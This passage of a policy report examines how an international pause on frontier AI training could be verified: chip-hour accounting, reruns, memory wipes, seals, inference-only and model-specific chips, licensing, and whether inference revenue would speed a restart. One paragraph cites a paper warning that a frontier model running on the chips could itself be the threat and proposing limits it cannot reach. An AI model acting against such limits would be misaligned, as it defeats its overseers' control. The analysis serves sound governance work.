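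A site with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If reruns suggest that the declared work needs 2.28 million, 5 per cent is unaccounted for. But the amount needed depends on the software's efficiency. If the operator had a secret way to do the same work with 20 per cent fewer chip-hours, the true unaccounted share would be 24 per cent. An error of this size could easily exceed the share inspectors are trying to find. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best efficiency a job can reach as another open problem.

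Demand also varies, so many chips will be idle at night. The simplest answer is to switch them off and have inspectors confirm it. Operators who need the chips ready could instead have them solve proof-of-work puzzles like those Monfared and colleagues tested. In one puzzle, a chip multiplies two large random matrices. The inspector can check the product by multiplying the matrices by a random list of numbers, which for matrices with 16,384 rows takes about 5,000 times less arithmetic than computing the product. But the chips would then use electricity on work nobody needs.

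Proof of memory works like the memory puzzle described earlier. Inspectors fill the memory that declared work doesn't need with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces at short notice. Counting memory is useful because training needs so much of it. In a pod of 128 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, 5 per cent of the memory is 512 gigabytes. If training takes 16 bytes per weight, that could be enough to train a model with 32 billion weights, but not a frontier model.

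A memory wipe goes further by erasing any undeclared model or unfinished results. The operator stops work and overwrites nearly all the pod's memory with random data, inspectors check a sample, and the operator reloads the approved model. The wipe has to be almost complete because a model with a billion 8-bit weights takes up only 0.01 per cent of the pod's memory. Inspectors would therefore need to know about all the memory in the pod, including any that the manufacturer reserves for its own software.

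Frequent wipes would be disruptive. Reloading a large model over the slow links described earlier would take hours, so each pod would need a separate fast connection that carries only approved weights. Wiping would also delete the KV caches of customers' unfinished work, so an AI agent reading a long document would have to start again every few minutes.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor attached to each chip, which could take snapshots of the memory and compare them with the declared job. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

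### Three standards, and what researchers have built

An informal online analysis concluded that inspectors could be confident of slowing training substantially only if they met at least one of three standards:

- They account for more than 95 per cent of the computing.
- They wipe the chips' memory every few minutes.
- They use reruns to keep hidden output below 0.01 per cent.

These thresholds are one researcher's judgement after about a week of work, based on many rough estimates. The researcher wrote that nobody had demonstrated any of the three, but later became more optimistic that engineers could develop proof of memory and accurate reruns at short notice.

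Published tests do not yet meet the hidden-output standard of 0.01 per cent. Rinberg and colleagues calculated a figure of 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times too high. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect 0.03 bits per token. If a token takes four bytes, that is about 0.1 per cent of the text, or ten times too high. Exact reruns could do better if operators accept fixed software.

The puzzle Monfared and colleagues tested gives only a rough indication for memory. Nobody appears to have published a working system that wipes a full rack and verifies the result.

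The closest result for computing is from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which compared the current flowing into an H200 with the declared work. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips would face about 270,000 false alarms a day. The test also looked for hidden training, which is easier than measuring what share of a chip's capacity the declared work used.

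### How accurate the accounting must be

Whether 95 per cent is enough depends on the training run that inspectors want to prevent. Take a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The table shows how long the unaccounted chips would take to complete three training runs: one at the draft treaty's ceiling, one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and one of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size.

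| Unaccounted share | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole site | 2.8 hours | 58 days | 1.3 years |
| 5% | 2.3 days | 3.2 years | 26 years |
| 1% | 12 days | 16 years | 130 years |
| 0.1% | 4 months | 160 years | 1,300 years |

Accounting for 95 per cent of this site's computing would make secret frontier training very slow, but it would do almost nothing to enforce the limits that Scher and colleagues propose. The unaccounted-for 5 per cent could reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft begins to require approval, in 34 minutes. To make a run of 10^24 FLOP take a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 32 chips, or 0.03 per cent of the site. That is unrealistic with present methods, so inspectors would have to rely on other evidence, such as interviews with staff, to enforce the lower limits.

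Accounting also gives less assurance about large runs across a whole country than at a single site. If a government had 2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors missed 5 per cent of their capacity, the missed capacity would equal that of the entire 100,000-chip site. It could finish 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 58 days if the chips worked together efficiently. Slow links between sites would make that difficult, which is a good reason to combine accounting with traffic caps.

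Better algorithms would steadily reduce the protection. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 3.2-year run would take only about four months after two years. To restore the original delay, inspectors would have to cut the share of computing that is unaccounted for from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

### Inspectors, cameras and seals

A network tap is useful only if nothing leaves the building by another route. Somebody has to trace the cables, count the chips against the register and look for radio transmitters. Staff could also carry saved answers out on a memory stick. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until more secure monitoring hardware is ready. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty around the clock would take at least nine people, each working 40 hours a week.

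Tamper-proof cameras can watch the racks, doors and cable entries when inspectors are away. Five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include these cameras, and six include challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a place they suspect. Cameras can show a technician adding a cable, but they can't show what a chip is calculating.

Seals cover places that nobody should need to touch, such as unused network ports and the cases around taps. Sealing every server in a hall of 100,000 H100s would take 12,500 seals, one for each eight-chip server, which is more than half as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency uses worldwide. Sealing racks instead would take fewer seals, but technicians have to open racks to replace broken parts. An inspector would need to watch each repair, record the serial numbers of the old and new parts, and fit a new seal.

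A broken seal shows that somebody opened a case, but not what they did inside. Inspectors could check the camera footage, test the equipment and rerun more of that rack's recent work. If they still couldn't tell what the chips had done, the operator would have to switch them off.

People who work at the site are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, and three of them rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are, so they would work best against a large training project that needs many engineers, and much less well against a few people fine-tuning a model on 32 chips.

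### Protecting customers' data, model weights and state secrets

Rerunning a request requires the original text, which might be a patient's history or a company's plans. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, inspectors receive the hashes but never see the text, which goes directly to the trusted cluster. If the cluster reports only whether each check passed, the results of 3,200 checks fit into 400 bytes, far too little to reveal the prompts.

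Failed checks are harder to handle because inspectors need to find out what went wrong. Inspectors could start by rerunning other requests from the same machine, which might reveal a fault without anyone reading the customer's text. Reading a prompt could be a last resort that requires both governments' consent. Without a clear rule, an inspector might claim to be investigating a mismatch in order to read valuable information.

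The trusted cluster also needs a copy of the model's weights, which makes it an attractive target for spies. Both governments would have to inspect the hardware, control access together and make sure that only the results could leave. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it among the things governments still need to build.

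Confidential computing, a feature of some AI chips, offers partial protection by encrypting data and letting the owner confirm which code is running. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the H100's version better suited to limited checks on single chips than to full frontier training runs. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have broken Nvidia's system at low cost, and that Nvidia doesn't claim to protect against advanced physical attacks. A government with access to the machines might well be able to carry out such an attack.

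The tap designed by Cankaya and colleagues does not need a processor that both sides trust. The operator splits the light in the cable that carries hashes to the inspectors, so the operator can see every bit they receive and confirm that nothing besides the hashes is leaking through it. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the tap needs, and neither can choose the result. These measures protect the tap, but the trusted cluster still has to handle the text and the weights.

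Secrecy matters more at military sites. Even hashes show when a site is busy and roughly how much it is doing, which could reveal preparations for an operation. The host government could keep the trusted cluster inside the base and release the results after a delay, though this would slow detection. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and vetting the monitoring equipment thoroughly. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could leak sensitive information and count this among its drawbacks.

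Some work may be too secret to rerun at all. If a weapons laboratory refused to let even a sealed cluster run its simulation codes, inspectors would have to count the chip-hours spent on those simulations as unaccounted for.

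## Chips that run approved models but cannot practically train

Inspectors would have much less to check if the chips in a building couldn't train a large model. In October 2026, researchers from Berkeley and elsewhere proposed a ten-year "hardwired pause" that relies on such chips. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, 2026) summarises the plan, and the newspaper Mint published the article in English.

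### Replacing the old chips

Governments would first stop production of chips that can train models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, and factories would make inference-only chips instead. As the new chips took over serving customers, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them in a renewed race.

The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. ASML relies on a single German company, Zeiss, for the machines' mirrors. Fithian told Nautilus that China has probably come closest to building the whole supply chain at home, but still needs foreign components. The researchers assume that the United States and China both want a pause if each can verify the other's compliance. Holliday thinks the United States could also pause alone for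 a while, which might make China interested in joining.

The old chips would have to run every AI service until the new ones arrived, so governments would need monitored facilities from the first day. Scher and Thiergart rate inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to four years. Factories would then need about 20 months to replace the old capacity at their recent rate of output. The old chips would stay in use for roughly two and a half to five and a half years, or between a quarter and just over half of a ten-year pause. The wait could be shorter because nobody would need to replace the chips that had been training frontier models.

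Gradual replacement would also let governments destroy old chips without interrupting services, by scrapping each batch once its replacement was working.

### What training needs and serving doesn't

Imagine a model with a single weight, which it multiplies by the input. If the weight is 3 and the input is 2, the output is 6, and serving a customer ends there. If the right answer was 10, training continues:

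1. The chip subtracts the right answer from the output. The error is −4.
2. It multiplies the error by the input to get the gradient, −8.
3. It moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction and stores the result. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 3.8 and the next output is 7.6.

Training a model with many layers also requires multiplying the error by the weights to pass it back to earlier layers. In a real model, these steps are all matrix multiplications, which the chip also needs for inference, so designers can't block training by leaving out that operation. They can reduce how much arithmetic a chip does, prevent it from storing new weights, or leave out the fast links to other chips. Leaving out the links would have much the same effect as capping traffic between existing chips.

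Cutting a chip's arithmetic capacity to prevent training would also slow its reading of prompts. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a GPU uses less than 10 per cent of its arithmetic capacity while generating text. But reading a prompt uses far more. An H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed needs about 14 seconds to read 100,000 tokens with a 70-billion-weight model. A chip with a twentieth of the arithmetic capacity would need almost five minutes, which would be a serious problem for an AI agent working through long documents.

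Chip companies have dealt with this by combining two kinds of hardware. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, Nvidia's LPX rack reads prompts on GPUs and writes answers on chips from Groq, whose inference business Nvidia acquired for $20 billion. AMD and Cerebras announced a similar combination in July 2026. These systems are built for inference, but they contain chips that can train models, so a hardwired pause would need a different way to read prompts.

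A twentyfold cut in arithmetic wouldn't be enough to stop frontier training. Two million of the slower chips could do as much arithmetic as 100,000 H100s, and the world already has far more than two million AI chips. With a thousandfold cut, an evader would need 100 million chips. Designers would therefore have to combine a cut in arithmetic with other restrictions.

One option is a chip that accepts only approved models. An authority would sign each model's hash with a secret key, and the chip would check the signature before loading the weights. Holliday says inference-only chips could work this way. But a language model also multiplies calculated values by one another when it compares each token with earlier ones. Someone who controlled the program could present an unapproved model's weights as calculated values. The chip would therefore need to restrict the order of operations as well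 as the weights. Scher and Thiergart think some existing inference chips may already be unsuitable for training because their order of operations is inflexible.

### A model built into the circuit

Designers could also make the weights part of the circuit. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Its HC1 chip stores them permanently in the silicon and has a small rewritable memory for the KV cache, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Even if someone trained better weights elsewhere, the chip could not store a full set of them.

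Taalas claims that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, and that the card draws about 200 watts. AI Central notes that nobody had independently tested these figures. The comparison may also exaggerate the chip's advantage, because an H200 normally serves many users at once. The claim implies that an H200 generates about 230 tokens per second for one user. If it could serve 74 users at that speed, it would match the HC1's single-user output while drawing about three and a half times as much power.

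The HC1's model is also very small by current standards. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 chips. Together they would draw 25 kilowatts if each used as much power as the HC1, and they would need links to pass results between parts of the model. A newer manufacturing process could reduce the number of chips.

Other companies have faster inference hardware in commercial use, but it lacks the same protection against training. Cerebras chips, which can also train models, run the same Llama model at about 1,900 tokens per second. OpenAI uses them to serve a coding model at more than 1,000 tokens per second. AI Central's *Cerebras* values the two companies' agreement at $10 billion for 750 megawatts of computing through 2028, or about $13 million per megawatt. Groq claimed in 2025 that its chips used between a third and a sixth as much power as Nvidia's,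 according to Mint's *The new chips designed to solve AI's energy problem*.

Fixing the weights also leaves users with a model that becomes outdated. The Finnish electronics site ETN, in *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, says that nobody can correct, fine-tune or replace such a model without making a new chip, and considers the approach unsuitable for cloud services. According to AI Central, the HC1 is a partial exception because its rewritable memory can also hold adapters, small files that change a model's behaviour.

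Eichengreen and colleagues argue that model-specific chips are unattractive today largely because developers replace frontier models so often. A pause would remove that problem, so manufacturers could sell the same chip for years. This answers the commercial objection well, but the safety objection remains. If researchers found three years into a pause that an approved model could help people make weapons, an adapter might not fix the problem, and governments would then have to switch off or replace every chip containing the model.

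Approved-model chips with rewritable memory would be more flexible, although someone might break the lock. Either type could strengthen the companies whose models are approved. According to the article in Mint, frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrain them.

### Using inference-only chips to help train

A chip sold as an "inference chip" is not necessarily bad at training. Scher and Thiergart cite a blog post that describes training on Amazon's Inferentia, a chip meant for inference. They conclude that inference-only chips would have to be especially inefficient at training to reassure other countries, and that people would work hard to get around the restrictions.

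An evader could also use inference-only chips to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, then update the weights on a smaller set of hidden GPUs. A similar concern arose over the H20, a GPU that Nvidia designed for sale to China under American export rules. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* treated the chip as a strong source of inference capacity, and the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* argued that inference had become central to training.

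Locked weights would interrupt this loop after the first update, because a chip that accepts only approved models would reject the new weights and a model-specific chip couldn't store them. But a developer could train an adapter instead, so the authority would have to sign every adapter too.

Neither type of chip would stop someone from saving an approved model's best answers and training a model on them elsewhere. The last batch in Sheng and colleagues' mathematics experiment contained 4,096 answers. At the speed Taalas claims, one HC1 could generate that many answers, each 4,000 tokens long, in 16 minutes. However, the HC1 runs a small model, which limits what another model could learn from its answers.

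Holliday says that a model couldn't improve itself by training a successor on inference-only chips. It could still help researchers design a training run for other hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using classifiers to check prompts, tool use and outputs for forbidden research, but this works only on monitored chips, so it would be risky to relax monitoring once inference-only chips arrive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that secure inference chips could let people keep AI hardware in many places, but only if inference itself is safe. A small translation model might meet that condition, but a model that can do AI research would not.

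### Licences for ordinary AI chips

Governments could instead add a licensing system to general-purpose AI chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) lists firmware-based licensing and allowance gating among recent proposals. In one version, each licence would cover a fixed amount of computing, and the chip would stop or slow down once it had used that amount. An allowance of 6 × 10^20 operations would last an H100 about a week at half its peak 8-bit speed.

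The chip would use up that allowance whether it was training or serving customers, so inspectors would still need to check the work before renewing the licence. But the system would make it easier to switch off suspect chips. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could veto an order to turn off its own chips. If each licence needed both governments' signatures, either could stop the chips by refusing to sign. That power would make the system hard to accept, since a government could use it in an unrelated dispute.

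| Type of chip | Main barrier to training | How to change the model | What remains if someone breaks the software lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose with licence | Withholding the licence | Load another model | A full-speed training chip |
| Inference-only, approved models | Signature check and restricted hardware | Get another model approved | A chip that trains slowly, if the hardware limits work |
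| Model-specific | Weights fixed in the circuit | Make new chips | The same main weights, possibly with unapproved adapters |

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* criticises existing proposals for offering only on-or-off control. It also points out that these proposals aim to stop unauthorised people from using chips, but a frontier model already running on the chips could itself be the threat. The paper calls for continuously variable limits that the model can't access. These could slow a dangerous model without shutting down everything else in the building, but inspectors would still have to know when to apply them.

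### Scientific preserves

Some research would still need training-capable chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest keeping them in "internationally governed scientific preserves", where researchers could run declared and transparent workloads. The hospital group's medical model could go there, as could protein models and simulations that need fast 64-bit arithmetic.

A preserve with 10,000 H100s would be useful to science without letting its host country quickly train a frontier model. At half their peak 8-bit speed, the chips could train the hospital's model in under an hour and a half, and one the size of ESM3 in 30 hours. A run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size would take almost 13 years. But if training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could train a model that matches Astra in about six months. Governments would have to shrink the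 preserve over time or make it very difficult for the host to seize.

Large simulations would be harder to accommodate. Matching the combined performance of the 500 fastest publicly listed supercomputers would take about 300,000 H100s, enough to repeat a training run of Astra's size in about five months. Splitting the chips among preserves in different countries would reduce the risk from the seizure of any one preserve. Weapons laboratories would need another arrangement, because they couldn't make their work transparent.

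### Whether the pause could last ten years

Eichengreen and colleagues think a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. They estimate that training a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Anyone evading the pause would have to convince the world throughout that time that the chips were doing something else.

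That estimate is based on today's training methods. The table shows how much computing it would take to match Astra after ten years of steady progress in those methods, starting from 4 × 10^27 FLOP. It also shows how long 1,000 H100s would need at half their peak 8-bit speed.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | FLOP needed after ten years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.9 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
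| 2-fold | 3.9 × 10^24 | 46 days |
| 3-fold | 6.8 × 10^22 | 19 hours |

At threefold algorithmic progress, even 16 H100s could match Astra in seven weeks, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure that inspectors could find a site with 1,000 of them. A ten-year pause therefore looks plausible only if it greatly slows algorithmic progress or if almost no training-capable chips remain outside official control. Having fewer chips for experiments would slow researchers, but by an amount that is probably unpredictable.

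Mint acknowledges that better algorithms could make cheating easier to hide, and that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. If the census missed 1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the missing chips could repeat Astra's estimated run in about eight months, provided they all worked together. Fithian answers that owners leave records when they buy expensive chips and claim tax deductions for them. Those records should work well for finding businesses' chips, but less well for finding those of a government hiding its own purchases.

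Their other answer is that countries would be in a repeated game, so a country that cheats for a short-term gain could lose the benefits of future cooperation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause from 2035 to 2040. It points out that if computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. In its model, cooperation can be sustained through month 31.8, about half of the planned five years, if the cost of monitoring is halved, but not even at the start if that cost is doubled. The hardwired pause would remove one source of this pressure by ending the growth in training-capable chips.

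### Making both kinds of chip in the same factories

Factories that make inference-only chips could also make training-capable ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips use. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in those chips. Because so few companies are involved, production is easier to monitor than chips already sold, and *The Closing Window* reaches the same conclusion.

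Inspectors would still have to tell inference-only chips from training chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that inspectors could check that factories were making phone chips and other non-AI products. Inference-only chips would be harder to check because they might differ from training chips only in a few circuits. Inspectors would need to compare the designs with the patterns used in the factory, and to test samples of the finished chips.

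Chips like the HC1 could make this easier because they need neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If they replaced GPUs for most inference, governments could close many of the factories that supply that memory and packaging. A country that wanted to make ordinary AI chips again would then have to reopen them, which would take time and be hard to hide. But this would work only if manufacturers could build much larger models into such chips at a reasonable cost.

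Otherwise, the hardwired pause would leave most of the chip industry intact, and working factories could resume production far sooner than a country could rebuild dismantled ones. Once back at full production, they could make enough chips for a run of Astra's size in nine days, assuming they made 12 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly what Epoch AI's estimates suggest for 2025.

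## Whether income from existing models would speed a restart

During a pause that permits inference, companies would still have income from running existing models. They could use it to buy chips, which would give factories the orders they need, and to secure electricity and keep engineers on the payroll. All of this could speed a restart of frontier training when the pause ends.

Anthropic's accounts are a good test of this argument. The company had to publish them to list on Nasdaq, where its shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

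### What Anthropic earns and how it uses its chips

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked for several years, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme.

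Most of Anthropic's computing doesn't serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the company's bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of the year like this:

| Use of computing, January to June 2026 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |

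The last two rows are estimates, because Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

Existing models can earn far more than they cost to run. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. A chip shortage may have raised these margins, since the company had more demand than it could meet and so had little reason to discount.

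Some of Anthropic's competitors depend much less on this income. Google and Meta earn money from advertising, and Microsoft from cloud services (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*). A ban on paid inference could ruin Anthropic, but Google could still pay for its chips and engineers with advertising revenue. Cutting off income from AI models would therefore do little to slow some of the companies best equipped to restart training.

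### How much of the spending is a bet on better models

Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Its signed purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at that rate. Nearly all of this is for computing. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). To recoup this spending, Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) notes.

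Shareholders are making the same bet. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. That is 26 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) lists this risk first. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI.

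A pause that investors expected to last would therefore cut off much of this money, even if companies could still sell inference. Investors' expectations can change quickly. Some lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within about a week in October, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). TechCentral.ie attributes the change to growth slowing from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third. A long pause would be much worse news for investors than this slowdown.

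Chip factories would lose orders too. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents by December 2026, and each lasts five years, owners would need to replace 10 million a year. Factories would sell about 30 million in 2026 if recent growth continued, so they could lose two-thirds of their AI business even without a legal cap on production.

Investors might keep paying for data centres if they expected a pause to end within a year or two, because the company with the most capacity would have a head start. Investment could then depend more on how long they expected the pause to last than on how much existing models earned.

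A pause also wouldn't take away the money companies have already raised. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, it expected another $79.4 billion from the listing, which would bring the total to roughly $211 billion.

This money could help a company wait as well as restart. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance its shareholders' financial interests with its public mission. That gives him some room to wait, but people who bought shares at a valuation of 26 times annual revenue will want the company to grow.

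### Prices when models stop improving

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents for the same amount of text, according to figures from the research company Morningstar cited by TechCentral.ie. This is a nearly sevenfold fall each year. If prices kept falling at that rate and customers used no more than they do now, Anthropic's $68 billion would shrink to about $10 billion after one year and $1.4 billion after two.

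A pause would probably slow the fall in prices. They have dropped partly because developers keep training smaller models that match older, larger ones, and the draft treaty would allow this only within its training limits. Faster chips and better serving software have also cut costs, but chip production might shrink during a pause, and Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on inference algorithms. Competition between companies would continue, but it can't push prices below cost for long. If serving takes 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic could cut its prices by at most 85 per cent before it lost money on the average request, and by less after paying its partners.

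A pause might protect Anthropic from some competitors. Epoch AI estimates, as quoted by TechCentral.ie, that models anyone can download trail the best paid ones by about four months on average. If nobody could train a frontier model, that gap could last for years. But downloadable models are already good enough for many jobs. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, they processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13 per cent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, which suggests that customers will pay much more for a better model when the work is difficult.

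More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. Anthropic would probably keep much of that revenue during a pause, because customers move to the newest model when it comes out and most would stay with the current one if nothing replaced it. It would lose the growth that comes from new models doing jobs that earlier ones couldn't.

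Those customers could also leave quickly. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many have no long-term contract, and that five of them provided about a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September.

### A low case and a high case

The table shows estimates of Anthropic's finances in the first year of a pause, starting from its third-quarter revenue rate of $67.8 billion a year. In the low case, customers use as much as before and prices fall by 70 per cent. In the high case, prices halve but the company sells its research computing to customers, which would let it serve about 3.5 times as much usage. Both cases assume that partner fees and marketing take 19 per cent of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, and that the contracts already signed cover all the computing.

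| First year of a pause, in billions of dollars | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20.3 | 118.7 |
| After partner fees and marketing | 16.5 | 96.1 |
| Computing commitments due | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| Left for salaries and everything else | −53.3 | 26.3 |

The high case requires customers to want 3.5 times as much of the same models. This has some support, since Anthropic says in its filing that demand exceeds its computing capacity, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks that even a 90 per cent price cut wouldn't reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. But some of that growth comes from better models, so it would probably slow during a pause.

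In the low case, Anthropic would have to pay its bills from savings. Its scheduled payments rise to an average of about $116 billion a year after September 2027, so its $211 billion in savings would last roughly two and a half years, not counting salaries. From early 2027, it could end its contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice, saving about $3.1 billion a month. It can't easily end most of its other contracts, and it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it doesn't use their chips.

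If Anthropic failed, Amazon and Google would still have the chips it uses in their data centres. They could run other companies' models on them, or train a model of their own after a pause. Low income would weaken the developer long before it reduced the hardware available for a restart.

### How many chips a restart needs

Consider a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size. To finish in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, with 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, a developer would need:

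5 × 10^26 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 65,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose the developer has access to a fleet of 3 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Google had in late 2025:

| Size of training run | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 65,000 | 2% |
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra, estimated) | 520,000 | 17% |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 650,000 | 22% |
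| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 6.5 million | More than twice the fleet |

The developer wouldn't need to buy chips for the first three runs. If it kept only a third of the fleet, which is about the share of Anthropic's computing that serves paying and free users, it would still have a million H100-equivalents. It could take 65,000 of these from spare capacity with little effect on customers. Taking 650,000 would mean slower service, higher prices or an end to free access.

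Electricity wouldn't delay the smaller run either. At 700 watts each, 65,000 H100s draw about 46 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, and a data centre serving customers already has that much power.

The developer also would not need much income. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the smallest run would cost about $420 million and the one ten times larger about $4.2 billion. Anthropic could pay for both out of its savings. A ban on selling inference would therefore make either run unaffordable only if it lasted long enough to exhaust those savings.

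The hardware example leaves out the experiments that come before a large run. A restarting developer would want far more than 65,000 chips if it had to work out new methods first, but it could use far fewer if it repeated a method that had already worked.

### Networks, engineers and data

If chips are plentiful, a restart would depend on how quickly a developer could connect them, bring back experienced staff and prepare the data.

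Under the traffic caps described earlier, the 65,000-chip run would need about 510 pods of 128 chips. If the fast switches and cables were still in storage on site, crews reconnecting 20 pods a day would finish in less than a month. Reconnecting 650,000 chips at that rate would take more than eight months, though a government could shorten this by sending more crews. If governments had scrapped the switches, the developer would have to order new ones or use the slower training methods that work over ordinary links.

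Income from existing models seems most likely to speed a restart by helping a company retain its engineers, who are harder to keep through a pause than equipment. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to thezvi. Permitted inference would still require many of the people who run large clusters and repair faults. It wouldn't require the specialists who design pre-training runs, who might move to other work or retire during a long pause. Keeping the 500 researchers most critical to frontier development, at an assumed $5 million a year each, would cost $2.5 billion a year. That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic has left in the high case, but in the low case it would add to a $53 billion loss.

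But a developer might need fewer specialists than in the past. Rijo reports that Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If current models can do much of the research, keeping them in service preserves some of the specialists' expertise even if the specialists have left.

The speed of a restart would also depend on practice. Anthropic warns investors that there is "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", and that a run can take weeks or months. A team that hadn't trained a frontier model for five years would probably want to run several smaller trials before risking a large one. Preparing data should be easier, because existing text would still be usable and developers might also have a stockpile of saved answers.

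A developer with its chips, switches and staff in place might finish its first frontier run in six or seven months, with one month to reconnect the chips, two or three for trials and three for the run. This is a rough guess. Losing the experienced staff could plausibly add a year, while doubling the number of chips might save only a few weeks.

### Civil uranium enrichment as a precedent

Governments have long allowed another industry, uranium enrichment for reactor fuel, even though it makes nuclear weapons easier to build. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Reactor fuel typically contains 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs about 90 per cent. Enrichment gets easier as the concentration of uranium-235 rises, so a plant that has reached 4 per cent has already done about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90.

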